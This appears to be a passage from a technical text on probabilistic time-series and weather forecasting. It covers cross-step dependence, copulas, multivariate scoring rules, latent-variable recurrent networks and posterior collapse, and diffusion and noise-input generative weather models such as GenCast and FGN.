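Suppose the retailer's daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the forecast for each of the next two days is exactly right, with a 90% interval from 67 to 133. Demand on the two days has a correlation of 0.8 because a warm spell raises both. The standard deviation of the two-day total is √(20² + 20² + 2 × 0.8 × 20 × 20), or about 38, and its 90% interval runs from 138 to 262. Treating the days as independent gives a standard deviation of 28 and an interval from 153 to 247, which covers only 78% of totals.

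Dependence between days also affects the chance that something happens at least once. If demand has a 10% chance of exceeding the warehouse's capacity on each of seven days, the chance that it does so during the week can be anywhere from 10%, if it happens on all seven days or none, to 70%, if it never happens on more than one. If the days are independent, the chance is 52%. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove the general result using copulas, which are functions that link marginal distributions into a joint one. Infinitely many copulas fit the same marginals, so the marginals alone don't determine the probability of an event that depends on several days. The original Chronos sampled whole paths, which include the dependence between steps. Its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 return quantiles for each step instead, which made them faster and more accurate but leaves that dependence out.

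A user can add the missing dependence between steps afterward. In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) measure the correlation ρ between neighboring values in the history and assume a correlation of ρ<sup>|i−j|</sup> between future steps *i* and *j*. They draw normal variables with these correlations, convert each to a probability level, and take the value at that level from the model's forecast for that step. On a collection of daily series, the method was 4 to 100 times as fast as sampling step by step, depending on the model, and its paths had a comparable or better correlation structure.

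The CRPS also improved at longer horizons. Since this score is computed separately for each step, the copula can't have caused the improvement. It must come from the one-pass marginals, which is further evidence that rollouts damage the distributions of later steps.

The assumed correlations are approximate. In the ten-step process, neighboring values have a correlation of 0.9, but the errors of forecasts one and two steps ahead have a correlation of only 0.67, because both forecasts start from the same known value. Even a rough assumption seems to help, though. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* that assuming a fixed high correlation between neighboring steps gave much of the improvement that came from estimating it.

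### Scores for whole paths

The energy score extends the CRPS to a vector of outcomes **y**, such as demand on several days:

ES(*F*, **y**) = E‖**X** − **y**‖ − ½ E‖**X** − **X**′‖,

where **X** and **X**′ are independent paths drawn from the forecast *F* and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. The variogram score compares differences between steps:

VS(*F*, **y**) = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> (|*y*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>j</sub>|<sup>0.5</sup> − E|*X*<sub>i</sub> − *X*<sub>j</sub>|<sup>0.5</sup>)².

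The energy score and the variogram score are both proper, but they are sensitive to different mistakes. If the retailer's forecast treats the two correlated days as independent, its expected energy score rises 3%, from 16.9 to 17.4, while its expected variogram score more than doubles. If the forecast has the right correlation but is 20 units too high on both days, the variogram score doesn't change, because the difference between the days is the same.

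Choi and colleagues observed a similar contrast in real forecasts. On 14 forecasting tasks with three foundation models, they kept the same set of predicted values at each step and changed only how they combined those values into paths. Adding dependence between steps improved the variogram score for those steps by about 20%, but it improved the energy score by less than 3%.

A small percentage change can still be easy to detect if the score varies little from case to case. Researchers disagree about whether the energy score or the variogram score detects wrong correlations better. *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, which introduced the variogram score, found it distinctly more sensitive. In simulations, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues also preferred it, with an exponent of 0.5 (*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate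 Scoring Rules*, 2021). But *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) used a statistical test to compare forecasts of uncorrelated variables and found that the energy score detected a false correlation of 0.4 about as clearly as the variogram score detected one of 0.6.

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, show how much depends on the kind of error. They fitted a model to solar power data, treated it as the truth, and damaged its forecasts in three ways. The table gives the loss of profit for a simulated power company and each score's chance of detecting the damage from 30 outcomes, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate:

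| Damage to the forecast | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

Both path scores are most likely to miss the most damaging error, which the CRPS always detects. The perfect detection of missing correlations is also an unusually favorable result. In harder simulated tests, where the logarithmic score would detect an error 80% of the time, the energy and variogram scores each detected missing positive correlations only about a quarter of the time. Marcotte and colleagues recommend evaluating on many more outcomes and sampled paths than is customary, and suggest combining scores such as the CRPS and the variogram score.

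Weather researchers have tried to make the energy score more sensitive by computing it separately in small neighborhoods of the map. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) points out that this score may no longer be strictly proper, because two forecasts can agree in every neighborhood and still differ in how distant places vary together. The study therefore adds the energy score of the whole map, given a small weight.

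## What do latent variables add to a recurrent model?

A recurrent network that samples its outputs can generate many possible futures, but all of their randomness enters through the outputs. The hidden state is a fixed function of the values so far, so two simulated paths stay identical until the network draws different values for them. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, argue that this suits speech badly, because speech varies a great deal but contains little noise. Most of the variation comes from who is speaking and what they are saying, which affects the waveform consistently over time. To change sounds, the network must turn a tiny difference in the drawn values into a large change in its hidden state. A network whose capacity is limited to keep it from memorizing its training data can't be this sensitive and also produce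 a clean signal. Chung and colleagues expect a compromise, in which the samples contain noise that the recordings don't.

They propose adding latent variables, which are unobserved random quantities inside a model that influence its outputs. Suppose the sandwich shop's model predicts morning and afternoon sales in one step. A coach comes on 35% of days and stays all day, so both halves of the day are busy or both are quiet. If the output head gives each half its own two-peaked distribution and samples the halves independently, about 46% of simulated days have one busy half and one quiet half, which never happens at the real shop. With a latent variable, the model can first draw whether a coach comes and then draw sales for both halves accordingly.

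### Inside one step

Chung and colleagues' variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) combines a recurrent network with a variational autoencoder, which learns to generate data from random latent variables. At step *t*, the model first computes a *prior*, the distribution of the latent variables *z*<sub>t</sub> before the new observation is known:

*z*<sub>t</sub> ∼ N(μ<sub>0,t</sub>, σ<sub>0,t</sub>²).

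A small network calculates the mean and standard deviation from the previous hidden state, *h*<sub>t−1</sub>. For the shop, this corresponds to the probability of a coach given past sales.

The model then generates the observation. A second network, the decoder, receives the drawn *z*<sub>t</sub> and *h*<sub>t−1</sub> and returns the output distribution:

*x*<sub>t</sub> ∼ N(μ<sub>x,t</sub>, σ<sub>x,t</sub>²).

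Finally, the recurrent network updates its state, *h*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *z*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t−1</sub>). Because the update includes *z*<sub>t</sub>, a single draw can influence every later step.

These operations are enough to generate sequences, but training needs one more, because the data contain no latent values. The probability of an observation is an average over all the latent values that could have produced it:

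*p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t−1</sub>) = ∫ *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *z*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t−1</sub>) *p*(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t−1</sub>) d*z*<sub>t</sub>.

The integral can't be calculated exactly because it contains neural networks. A third network, the encoder, therefore takes the actual observation and estimates which latent values produced it. Its output is the *approximate posterior*, *q*(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t−1</sub>), which is also a bell curve.

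For a single step, leaving out *h*, the probability of the observation equals E<sub>q</sub>[*p*(*x* | *z*) *p*(*z*) / *q*(*z* | *x*)]. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log *p*(*x*) ≥ E<sub>q</sub>[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log *q* − log *p* over draws from *q*. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Adding up the steps gives the bound that training maximizes:

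log *p*(*x*<sub>1:T</sub>) ≥ E<sub>q</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> [log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *z*<sub>≤t</sub>, *x*<sub>&lt;t</sub>) − KL(*q*(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>≤t</sub>, *z*<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ‖ *p*(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;t</sub>, *z*<sub>&lt;t</sub>))].

The first term is higher when the decoder can reproduce the observation from the latent values. The second is a penalty for information that the encoder gets from the observation but that isn't in the prior. The penalty is needed because the encoder can't be used for future steps, where the model has to draw from the prior. Suppose the prior probability of a coach is 35%, and the encoder identifies coach days with certainty. The penalty is log(1/0.35), or 1.05 nats, on a coach day and 0.43 on an ordinary day, which averages 0.65 nats. The bound is exact if *q* is the true posterior. During training, *z* is computed as μ + σε, with ε drawn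 from a standard normal distribution, so that gradients can pass through the random draw.

Each decoder output is a single bell curve, but averaging over *z*<sub>t</sub> can produce several peaks. At the fork in the road, a decoder that returns +1 when a standard normal *z* is positive and −1 when it is negative puts probability on both roads and none in between. Bayer and Osendorfer (2014) make this argument in general terms in *Variational inference of latent state sequences using Recurrent Networks*. They also warn that if the latent values at different steps are independent, only the generating network can carry information from one step to the next, so they use a random walk as the prior instead. In STORN, another of their 2014 models, the latent variables feed into the hidden state but are independent across steps under the prior. The VRNN's prior depends on the whole history through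 *h*<sub>t−1</sub>.

### Speech improved, handwriting hardly did

Chung and colleagues trained the networks on raw sound, with 200 consecutive amplitudes (about an eightieth of a second) as one step. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test sequence, and higher is better. TIMIT contains sentences read by 630 speakers, and Blizzard contains 300 hours of one speaker. The third dataset consists of coughs, screams and laughter.

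| Network | TIMIT | Blizzard | Coughs etc. | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one bell curve | −1,900 | 3,539 | −984 | 1,016 |
| Plain, mixture of 20 | 26,643 | 7,413 | 18,865 | 1,358 |
| Latent, independent prior, one bell curve | 29,639 | 9,188 | 19,638 | 1,353 |
| Latent, history-based prior, one bell curve | 30,235 | 9,516 | 21,332 | 1,354 |
| Latent, history-based prior, mixture of 20 | 29,604 | 9,392 | 21,219 | 1,384 |

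The values for the latent networks are estimates from 40 samples. The guaranteed lower bound for the best TIMIT result is 28,805, which still beats the plain network with a mixture head. Making the prior depend on history mattered more on coughs and screams than on TIMIT. With an independent prior, the latent network achieved only 31% of the gain over that plain network on coughs and screams, compared with 83% on TIMIT.

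On handwriting, the latent network with a Gaussian head did slightly worse than the plain network with a mixture head. With a mixture head, the latent network beat that plain network by 26 nats per line, or 2%, about as much as Graves had gained from extra layers and noisy weights. Chung and colleagues also report that the latent network's handwriting kept one style throughout, while the plain networks' tended to drift between styles, but they judged this by eye.

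### Were the plain networks handicapped?

Each step of handwriting data consists of three numbers, while each step of speech consists of 200 amplitudes. Lai, Dai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Re-examination of the Role of Latent Variables in Sequence Modeling* that this explains why latent variables help more with speech. Earlier comparisons had used factorized outputs, in which the decoder predicts each amplitude independently, given the state. Neighboring amplitudes are strongly correlated, and a plain recurrent network with factorized outputs cannot represent that correlation. A latent network can, because all 200 predictions depend on the same *z*<sub>t</sub>.

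Lai and colleagues first reproduced the gap. With factorized outputs, a plain network reached 32,745 on TIMIT and a latent network reached 69,296. They then gave a plain network a crude way to use the correlation. It predicted one in every three amplitudes from the past, then the rest from the past and those first amplitudes. This split reached 72,067 without learned latent variables. Choosing 50 of the 200 amplitudes at random to predict first still gave 66,122. On Blizzard, the best split also narrowly beat the latent network, but on VCTK, a third speech dataset, it fell slightly short.

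The split imitates something that an encoder could learn to do. If the encoder simply copies some amplitudes *x*<sup>a</sup> into *z*<sub>t</sub>, the prior must predict them from the past and the decoder can use them to predict the rest, *x*<sup>b</sup>. The bound for that step then becomes

log *p*(*x*<sup>a</sup> | past) + log *p*(*x*<sup>b</sup> | *x*<sup>a</sup>, past),

which is ordinary prediction in two stages.

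The gap might also have arisen because latent variables help when the next step is very uncertain. To test this separately, Lai and colleagues kept only one amplitude in every 50 or 200, so that each step was a single number, far in time from the previous one and hard to predict. The plain network scored higher than the latent-variable model on all three speech datasets at both spacings. On TIMIT, it scored 20,655 against 14,469 at a spacing of 50, and 4,124 against −1,137 at a spacing of 200.

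They also gave both kinds of network an output that predicts each amplitude conditional on those before it. The plain network reached 109,641 on TIMIT and the latent one 107,912. When they treated the recording as one long sequence with a single amplitude per step, the plain network reached 117,721 and the latent one 109,284. The plain network also did better in every such comparison on the other datasets, which included music and handwriting.

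Some of these margins may be too small to matter. Lai and colleagues trained the latent networks on a lower bound on the likelihood, and in Chung and colleagues' best TIMIT result the bound was about 5% below the estimated likelihood. If the 2019 scores are bounds too, we can't tell which network is better from a difference of 1.6%, such as the one between 107,912 and 109,641. A difference that small still rules out the kind of advantage that the factorized comparison suggested.

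*Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (Havtorn, Borgholt and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with a more reliable measure. Digital audio takes only discrete values, so density scores have the same loophole as they do for whole-number sales. The paper therefore uses probabilities, scored in bits per amplitude, where lower is better. With one amplitude per step, an LSTM scored 10.97 bits on TIMIT and a VRNN at most 11.09. With 64 amplitudes per step, the LSTM scored 13.34, the VRNN at most 12.54, and a model with five layers of latent variables at most 11.78. The latent variable models scored better than the LSTM only when each step contained many amplitudes, and the best result, 10.88 bits, came from a network without latent variables that handled one amplitude at a time.

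The 2019 tests therefore refute the claim that speech requires a random hidden state, but not the reasoning behind the coach example, because values within a step do depend on each other and a latent variable can represent this. A shop that predicts the afternoon after seeing its simulated morning can also represent this dependence, but it has to make its predictions one after another. Lai and colleagues' factorized latent network took 0.94 hours for 40,000 training updates on TIMIT, while the plain networks that scored 109,641 and 117,721 took 9.92 and 37.48 hours. Training the first of these plain networks on shorter excerpts cut its time to 1.7 hours, and it still scored 101,713.

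Latent variables can also be useful as descriptions of the data. Havtorn and colleagues trained speech recognizers on the representations that different models had learned without labels. With ten minutes of labeled speech, a recognizer that used the five-layer model's latent variables got 42.7% of phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) wrong, compared with 46.1% for one that used the LSTM's hidden state.

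### Posterior collapse

A network with latent variables may learn to ignore them. In the shop example, suppose busy and quiet sales never overlap. If a head predicts the two halves of the day independently, uncertainty about which peak applies adds 0.65 nats to the loss for each half, for a total of 1.29. A latent variable reduces this total to 0.65. But predicting the afternoon from the morning gives the same reduction, so the latent variable then adds no benefit. Early in training, the encoder is inaccurate, and using it makes the bound worse overall. The easiest way to improve the bound is then to make the posterior equal to the prior, which brings the KL term to zero.

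This is posterior collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) defines its extreme form as mutual information of about zero between the data and the latent variables. The VRNN is vulnerable because each observation also reaches the next prediction through the hidden state, which, as Havtorn and colleagues point out, bypasses the latent variables. After a collapse, the predictive distribution is only as good as the one the output head can produce by itself. A user who then samples *z*<sub>t</sub> at each step but feeds back only the decoder's mean will get the same simulated future every time.

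Some remedies weaken the decoder, for example by hiding random words of the input from it. Others reduce the penalty for using the latent variables. In KL annealing, the weight on the KL term starts low and rises during training, in one common schedule from 0.2 to 1 over 16,000 updates. *Z-Forcing* (Goyal, Sordoni and colleagues, 2017) leaves the decoder unchanged and gives the latent variables an additional task. A second recurrent network processes the sequence backward, so its state at step *t* summarizes what comes later. The encoder receives this state, and an extra term in the training objective trains *z*<sub>t</sub> to predict it. This encourages *z*<sub>t</sub> to carry information about the rest of the sequence that the decoder can use.

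This extra term raised the bound on Blizzard from 14,435 to 15,430, while KL annealing alone lowered it to 14,226. On TIMIT, the term raised the bound from 68,132 to 69,530, and to 70,469 when combined with annealing. These networks had factorized outputs, which left correlations within each step for the latent variables to capture.

On film reviews, the same method made the latent variables active without improving the predictions. As Goyal and colleagues strengthened the extra term, the KL divergence rose from 0.12 to 3.03 and then 9.82. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty, worsened from 53.1 to 53.4 and then 58.8 on the more accurate of their two estimates. A language model's output head can already represent any distribution over the next word, so a latent variable has little to add, and forcing the network to use it can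 make predictions worse. A collapse is therefore a fault only if the latent variables were meant to supply something the rest of the model can't.

A designer can also make a model rely on its latent variables by denying the decoder direct access to past observations. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) explores this for text by moving the dependence between steps into the latent variables and letting the decoder produce all the words in parallel. Havtorn and colleagues tested a speech model whose decoder receives no past observations. With 64 amplitudes per step, it needed at most 12.17 bits, which was better than the VRNN but worse than the five-layer model, whose decoder does depend on past observations.

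### Noise or hidden order?

An irregular series may come from chance, or from a deterministic process so sensitive to its starting point that it looks random. Ahmadi and Tani (2018), in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*, show that the weight *w* on the KL term in the objective can determine which kind of process a network learns. Their network, PV-RNN, receives no observations as inputs. During training, its prediction errors adjust a separate set of numbers for each sequence, and these numbers determine the posterior.

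The training data were ten sequences of 24 digits from a simple machine that repeats a cycle of three. It produces a 1, then a 0, and then a random digit, which is 1 with a probability of 70%. Ahmadi and Tani started each trained network from the latent state of a training sequence and let it continue by itself:

| Weight *w* | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step of the first difference from the training sequence | 22 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
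| Variance between repeated runs | 0.00003 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence from the data's probabilities | 5.04 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 5.61 |

The last row compares the frequencies of all 12-digit strings in the data with those in a long sequence from the network. With *w* = 0.1, the network had memorized the training sequences, including the random digits, and its latent noise was close to zero. It still produced irregular output when left to run, because of deterministic chaos. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby states move apart, was about 0.1 per step, so a small difference in state doubled roughly every seven steps. Repeated runs from the same state were almost identical, so the network's predictions showed no uncertainty about digits that were in fact random.

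With *w* = 0.0001, the prior was under almost no pressure to match the posterior, so it stayed close to its random initial values, and the network made mistakes even on the two fixed digits. With *w* = 0.025, the network had learned which digit was random, since the latent noise was large at that digit and small at the other two.

A weight that works well for one task may work poorly for another. In a second experiment, the data were hand-drawn circles, figure eights and triangles in a partly random order, and the best weight was 0.00025, a hundred times smaller than in the first. With that weight, the network predicted the next shape correctly in all 32 test sequences, compared with 81% at both extremes of the weights tested. Ahmadi and Tani found these values by trying several, and their attempts to learn the weight during training failed. The ordinary bound has a weight of 1, which behaved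 like 0.1 on the digits. The small dataset may explain this, since a network trained for 500,000 passes over 240 digits could easily memorize them.

Even a network that has learned the right amount of noise may be badly overconfident when the dynamics change. In *Variational Hyper RNN for Sequence Modeling*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2020) trained VRNNs on pairs of numbers that followed fixed linear rules with changing amounts of noise. Their largest VRNN had an estimated log-likelihood of −5.43 per step on similar test data, but −334,173 on noise-free sequences in which the rule changed partway through. With a bell-curve output, the second score corresponds to errors of about 800 predicted standard deviations. A version with fewer parameters, whose latent variables also rescale the network's weights, scored −4.27 on the same sequences. Its score fell to −3,005 on very long sequences, whose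 values can grow far beyond the training range.

### Random states in learned simulators

Stochastic hidden states are now common in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Many agents practice inside a world model, a network that has learned to simulate the agent's surroundings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a common design, the recurrent state-space model:

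*h*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *z*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>), *z*<sub>t</sub> ∼ *p*(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>),

where *a*<sub>t−1</sub> is the agent's last action. The model predicts the next observation and the reward from *h*<sub>t</sub> and *z*<sub>t</sub>. Apart from the actions and rewards, this is very close to the VRNN. The deterministic part serves as memory, and the random part represents what the memory can't determine. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, tests four agents of this type from the Dreamer family. While an agent acts, its encoder uses each new observation to infer the state. In imagined rollouts there are no observations, so the model relies on the prior.

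*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) makes a stricter split between what the decoder stores and what the latent variable stores. The encoder receives both the old and new states, and the decoder's weights can store everything about the transition that follows from the old state and the action. The latent variable then needs to store only what the old state and the action don't determine.

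*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) uses discrete latent variables in its driving simulator, and replacing them with Gaussian ones reduced the agent's final performance. Both versions are random, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent would perform without randomness.

*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) also tested deterministic versions, on simulated walking and object-handling tasks. The model represents a state as 512 entries, each with one of 15 codes, and predicts probabilities for the next codes. Agents learned faster with discrete states than with continuous ones, and faster still when the discrete transitions were random. Scannell and colleagues attribute the further gain to random sampling during training rather than to the loss. The random version trained on cross-entropy and the deterministic one on squared error, but a deterministic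 version trained on cross-entropy didn't show the improvement. Continuous states with random transitions, whether drawn from one bell curve or a mixture, sometimes helped with walking but did very badly at handling objects.

The benefit probably has little to do with forecasting uncertainty, since Scannell and colleagues observe it in deterministic environments. Their agent plans with the average of the codes because sampling "introduces unwanted stochasticity". During training, the model does sample each predicted state and continue from it, which may make it more robust to its own errors in a rollout. These experiments measure agents' rewards, so a model could do well in them with poorly calibrated predictions.

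Some forecasting models also still use latent variables. Besher and colleagues cite Graph-EFM, a 2024 weather model that places them on a hierarchy of coarse and fine grids, so that one draw can affect the weather over a large region. They add that forecasting models based on variational autoencoders remain prone to posterior collapse and overly smooth predictions. In *VLBM* (2026), which forecasts several related series, the encoder receives the actual future during training, and the prior learns to match the encoder's output from the past alone, much as in Z-forcing. *Variational Streaming Flow* (2026) draws its latent variable once per forecast and uses it at every later moment, so two simulated futures can pass through the same physical state and then diverge.

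## Can a model be trained to generate whole possible futures?

A latent variable model needs an encoder during training to estimate the random values behind each observation. Newer generative forecasters skip the encoder and learn to turn random numbers directly into a complete future. Running one fifty times with different random numbers gives fifty possible futures. Weather is a good test because a global forecast contains millions of values that must be consistent with each other, and forecasters can check it against new observations every day.

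### Blurred weather

Most of the first neural weather models minimized squared error, so they learned to predict the mean of the possible futures. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimeters of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability, and none on the other. The model would predict 20 millimeters for both towns, an outcome that will not happen.

In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in GraphCast, a deterministic model from Google DeepMind. They computed power spectra, which show how much a map varies at each length scale, for forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis in 2019. One day ahead, GraphCast's humidity map already had less short-wavelength variation than ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Fifteen days ahead, it had even less. GraphCast's winds were also much too weak on average. If the wind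 is equally likely to blow at 10 meters per second from the east or from the west, averaging the two possibilities gives a wind of zero.

Starting a deterministic model from many slightly different initial states produces an ensemble, but each member is still close to an average of possible futures. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast and compared it with ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The GraphCast ensemble was consistently overconfident. It had a better CRPS than ENS in 24% of comparisons of regional averages but only 7% of comparisons of regional maxima, as expected if blurring lowers the peaks.

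Changing the training loss can sharpen a single forecast. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) retrained GraphCast with a modified squared error that preserves the strength of variations at each scale, which improved its predictions of cyclone intensity and surface wind. A sharp single forecast still places the storm over one town and gives no probability that it will hit the other.

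Deterministic models also tend to underpredict record-breaking weather, and by more when the record falls by a larger margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the mean would show this pattern, which some researchers have taken as evidence that neural networks can't predict conditions beyond their training data. In the simulation with the ideal and climatological forecasters, the state μ came from N(0, 1) and the outcome from N(μ, 1). The true mean μ averages 1 among cases where the outcome is 2, and 2 among cases where the outcome is 4. The shortfall doubles from 1 to 2 even though every forecast was ideal, because selecting extreme outcomes also selects cases where the outcome happened to land far from its mean. It is fairer to test whether a model gives the right probability to a record, which requires a predictive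 distribution.

### Turning noise into a future

A diffusion model generates a future through many small corrections. In training, a program adds noise of varying strength to a real future state, and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the past. The loss is usually squared error, so the network still learns a mean. But this mean covers only the futures compatible with the noisy version, and fewer remain as the noise decreases.

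The fork in the road shows how this avoids the midpoint. Let the vehicle's position *y* be exactly +1 or −1, and let the noisy version be *x* = *y* + σ*n*, where *n* is standard normal noise and σ is the noise level. The best estimate of *y* under squared error is

*D*(*x*, σ) = E[*y* | *x*] = tanh(*x*/σ²).

To generate a position, the model starts with a random *x* at a high noise level and lowers the noise step by step. A simple rule for going from σ to a lower level σ′ is

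*x*′ = *D* + (σ′/σ)(*x* − *D*),

which shrinks the candidate's distance from the current estimate in proportion to the noise. Starting from *x* = 5 at σ = 10, this gives:

| Noise level σ | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate *x* | 5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Estimate *D* | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 | – |

The first estimate is close to 0, the point between the roads that an ordinary squared-error forecast would return. By the third column, the candidate fits the right-hand road much better than the left-hand one, so the estimate moves toward the right. A start at −5 leads to −1 in the same way, so half of all random starts end on each road.

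Flow matching is a closely related method. It mixes a noise sample *z* with a real future *y* to get *x*<sub>s</sub> = (1 − *s*)*z* + *sy*, and trains a network to predict the direction *y* − *z* from *x*<sub>s</sub> and *s*. To generate a future, the model starts at a random *z* and follows the predicted direction in small steps from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1. ArchesWeatherGen, one of the models that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested, makes a deterministic forecast and then uses flow matching to generate the part that this forecast misses.

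### One step of GenCast

GenCast is a diffusion model that predicts more than 80 weather quantities at each point of a global grid with a spacing of 0.25 degrees. To predict the weather twelve hours ahead, it takes the current state and the one twelve hours earlier. Its first candidate for the change over the next twelve hours is pure noise, which it refines in a fixed number of steps. In each step, a network maps the candidate and the two weather states onto a mesh that covers the globe, uses attention to exchange information between neighboring mesh points, and maps the result back to the grid as a less noisy candidate. GenCast then adds the final candidate to the current state to get one possible state of the weather twelve hours ahead.

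The model then uses that state as an input, draws new noise and generates the next twelve hours. Thirty repetitions give a fifteen-day forecast, and a different series of noise maps gives a different forecast. Price and colleagues trained the network only on single steps, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, yet the fifteen-day forecasts stayed stable. Individual GenCast forecasts kept nearly the same power spectrum as ERA5 even on the last day. The average of 50 of them was blurred in much the same way as GraphCast's forecast, so the individual forecasts are sharp because the model generates each future separately.

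On data from 2019, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of quantity, altitude and lead time. The improvement was often 10% to 30% in the first few days. Its spread-skill ratios were usually close to 1 and its rank histograms were mostly flat. Its CRPS was also about 20% better over the first two days for the total output of groups of wind farms, which depends on how winds at different places vary together.

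Price and colleagues also estimated the value of cyclone warnings for someone whose loss, if unprepared, would be 100 times the cost of preparing. That person should act whenever the probability of a cyclone exceeds 1%. Measured by the gain over relying on long-run frequencies, GenCast's forecasts were worth 11% more than ENS's one day ahead and 106% more five days ahead. For these comparisons, the researchers scored each system against the dataset that provided its starting states, a choice that can affect rankings.

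### A noise input and a two-sample loss

FGN, the Google DeepMind model with six-hour steps, generates each state in a single pass through the network. For each step it draws 32 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and feeds them into the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values and then multiply and shift them. In an ordinary network the multipliers and shifts are fixed after training, but in FGN they depend on the 32 numbers. Each draw therefore produces a slightly different network. Alet and colleagues write its weights as θ = θ* + Δε, where ε is the vector of 32 numbers and training sets both θ* and Δ.

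Something in the loss has to stop the network from ignoring the noise. For each training example, FGN generates two states from independent noise draws and computes the following loss at every location and for every quantity:

½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two generated values and *y* is the true one. This is the "fair" CRPS for two samples. On average over the noise, it equals the CRPS of the full distribution that the network would produce with unlimited samples.

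Without the last term, the loss would be an absolute error, and the network could minimize it by returning the median every time. To see what the last term changes, let *F*(*z*) be the probability that a generated value is at most *z*, and let *G*(*z*) be the same for the true outcome. The distance between two values is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them, so

E|*X* − *Y*| = ∫ [*F*(1 − *G*) + *G*(1 − *F*)] d*z* and E|*X* − *X*′| = 2∫ *F*(1 − *F*) d*z*.

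Subtracting half of the second from the first gives the expected loss:

∫ (*F* − *G*)² d*z* + ∫ *G*(1 − *G*) d*z*.

The network cannot change the second integral. The first is zero only if *F* = *G*, so a network that always returns the same value cannot reach the minimum loss unless the outcome is certain. At the fork, returning 0 every time has an expected loss of 1. A network that returns +1 or −1 at random is also 1 away from the outcome on average, but two independent draws are 1 apart on average, so the last term reduces the expected loss to 0.5.

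The weight of that term must be exactly ½. The ordinary CRPS formula, applied to the two samples as if they were the whole forecast, would multiply |*x*₁ − *x*₂| by ¼. Repeating the derivation with this weight gives 2*G* − ½, cut off at 0 and 1, as the best *F*. A perfectly trained network would then generate only values between the 25% and 75% quantiles of *G*, and half of all outcomes would fall outside that range.

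The noise accounts for chance, but not for uncertainty about the trained weights. To include some of that uncertainty, Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting points. Each network generates a quarter of the ensemble's trajectories, producing every step of them for all fifteen days. In the last stages of training, each network also generates up to eight steps in a row from its own outputs, and the loss covers all of these steps, so the network trains on the kind of inputs it receives in a rollout. This multi-step training helped, but FGN produced good forecasts without it.

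### Coherent maps from separate scores

FGN's loss scores each location separately, so it doesn't directly reward the network for making its forecasts at different locations vary together. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *FourCastNet 3* that shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble independently at each point on the map would leave the CRPS optimal but make the resulting maps physically meaningless.

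FGN's maps are nevertheless coherent. Its CRPS for regional averages was 8.7% better than GenCast's on average, although GenCast learns to generate whole maps and FGN doesn't. Alet and colleagues think this is because of how noise enters the network. One forecast step has 87 million outputs but only 32 random inputs, and those inputs act on every location through the same weights. The network can't draw separate noise for each place, so it can't produce shuffled maps. If conditions at neighboring points are similar, the same weights and noise will also tend to shift both forecasts in the same direction.

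This makes coherence likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the example with two towns, a network with one random input could correctly predict rain for the first town when the input is positive and for the second when it is negative. But it could also predict rain for both towns when the input is positive and for neither when it is negative. Each town still has a 50% chance of rain, so the loss is the same. The result depends on which solution the architecture makes easier to learn. Alet and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, but they did test whether other parts of the system were responsible. A smaller version used one network and no multi-step training, so nothing in its training rewarded coherence, but it still beat GenCast on almost everything.

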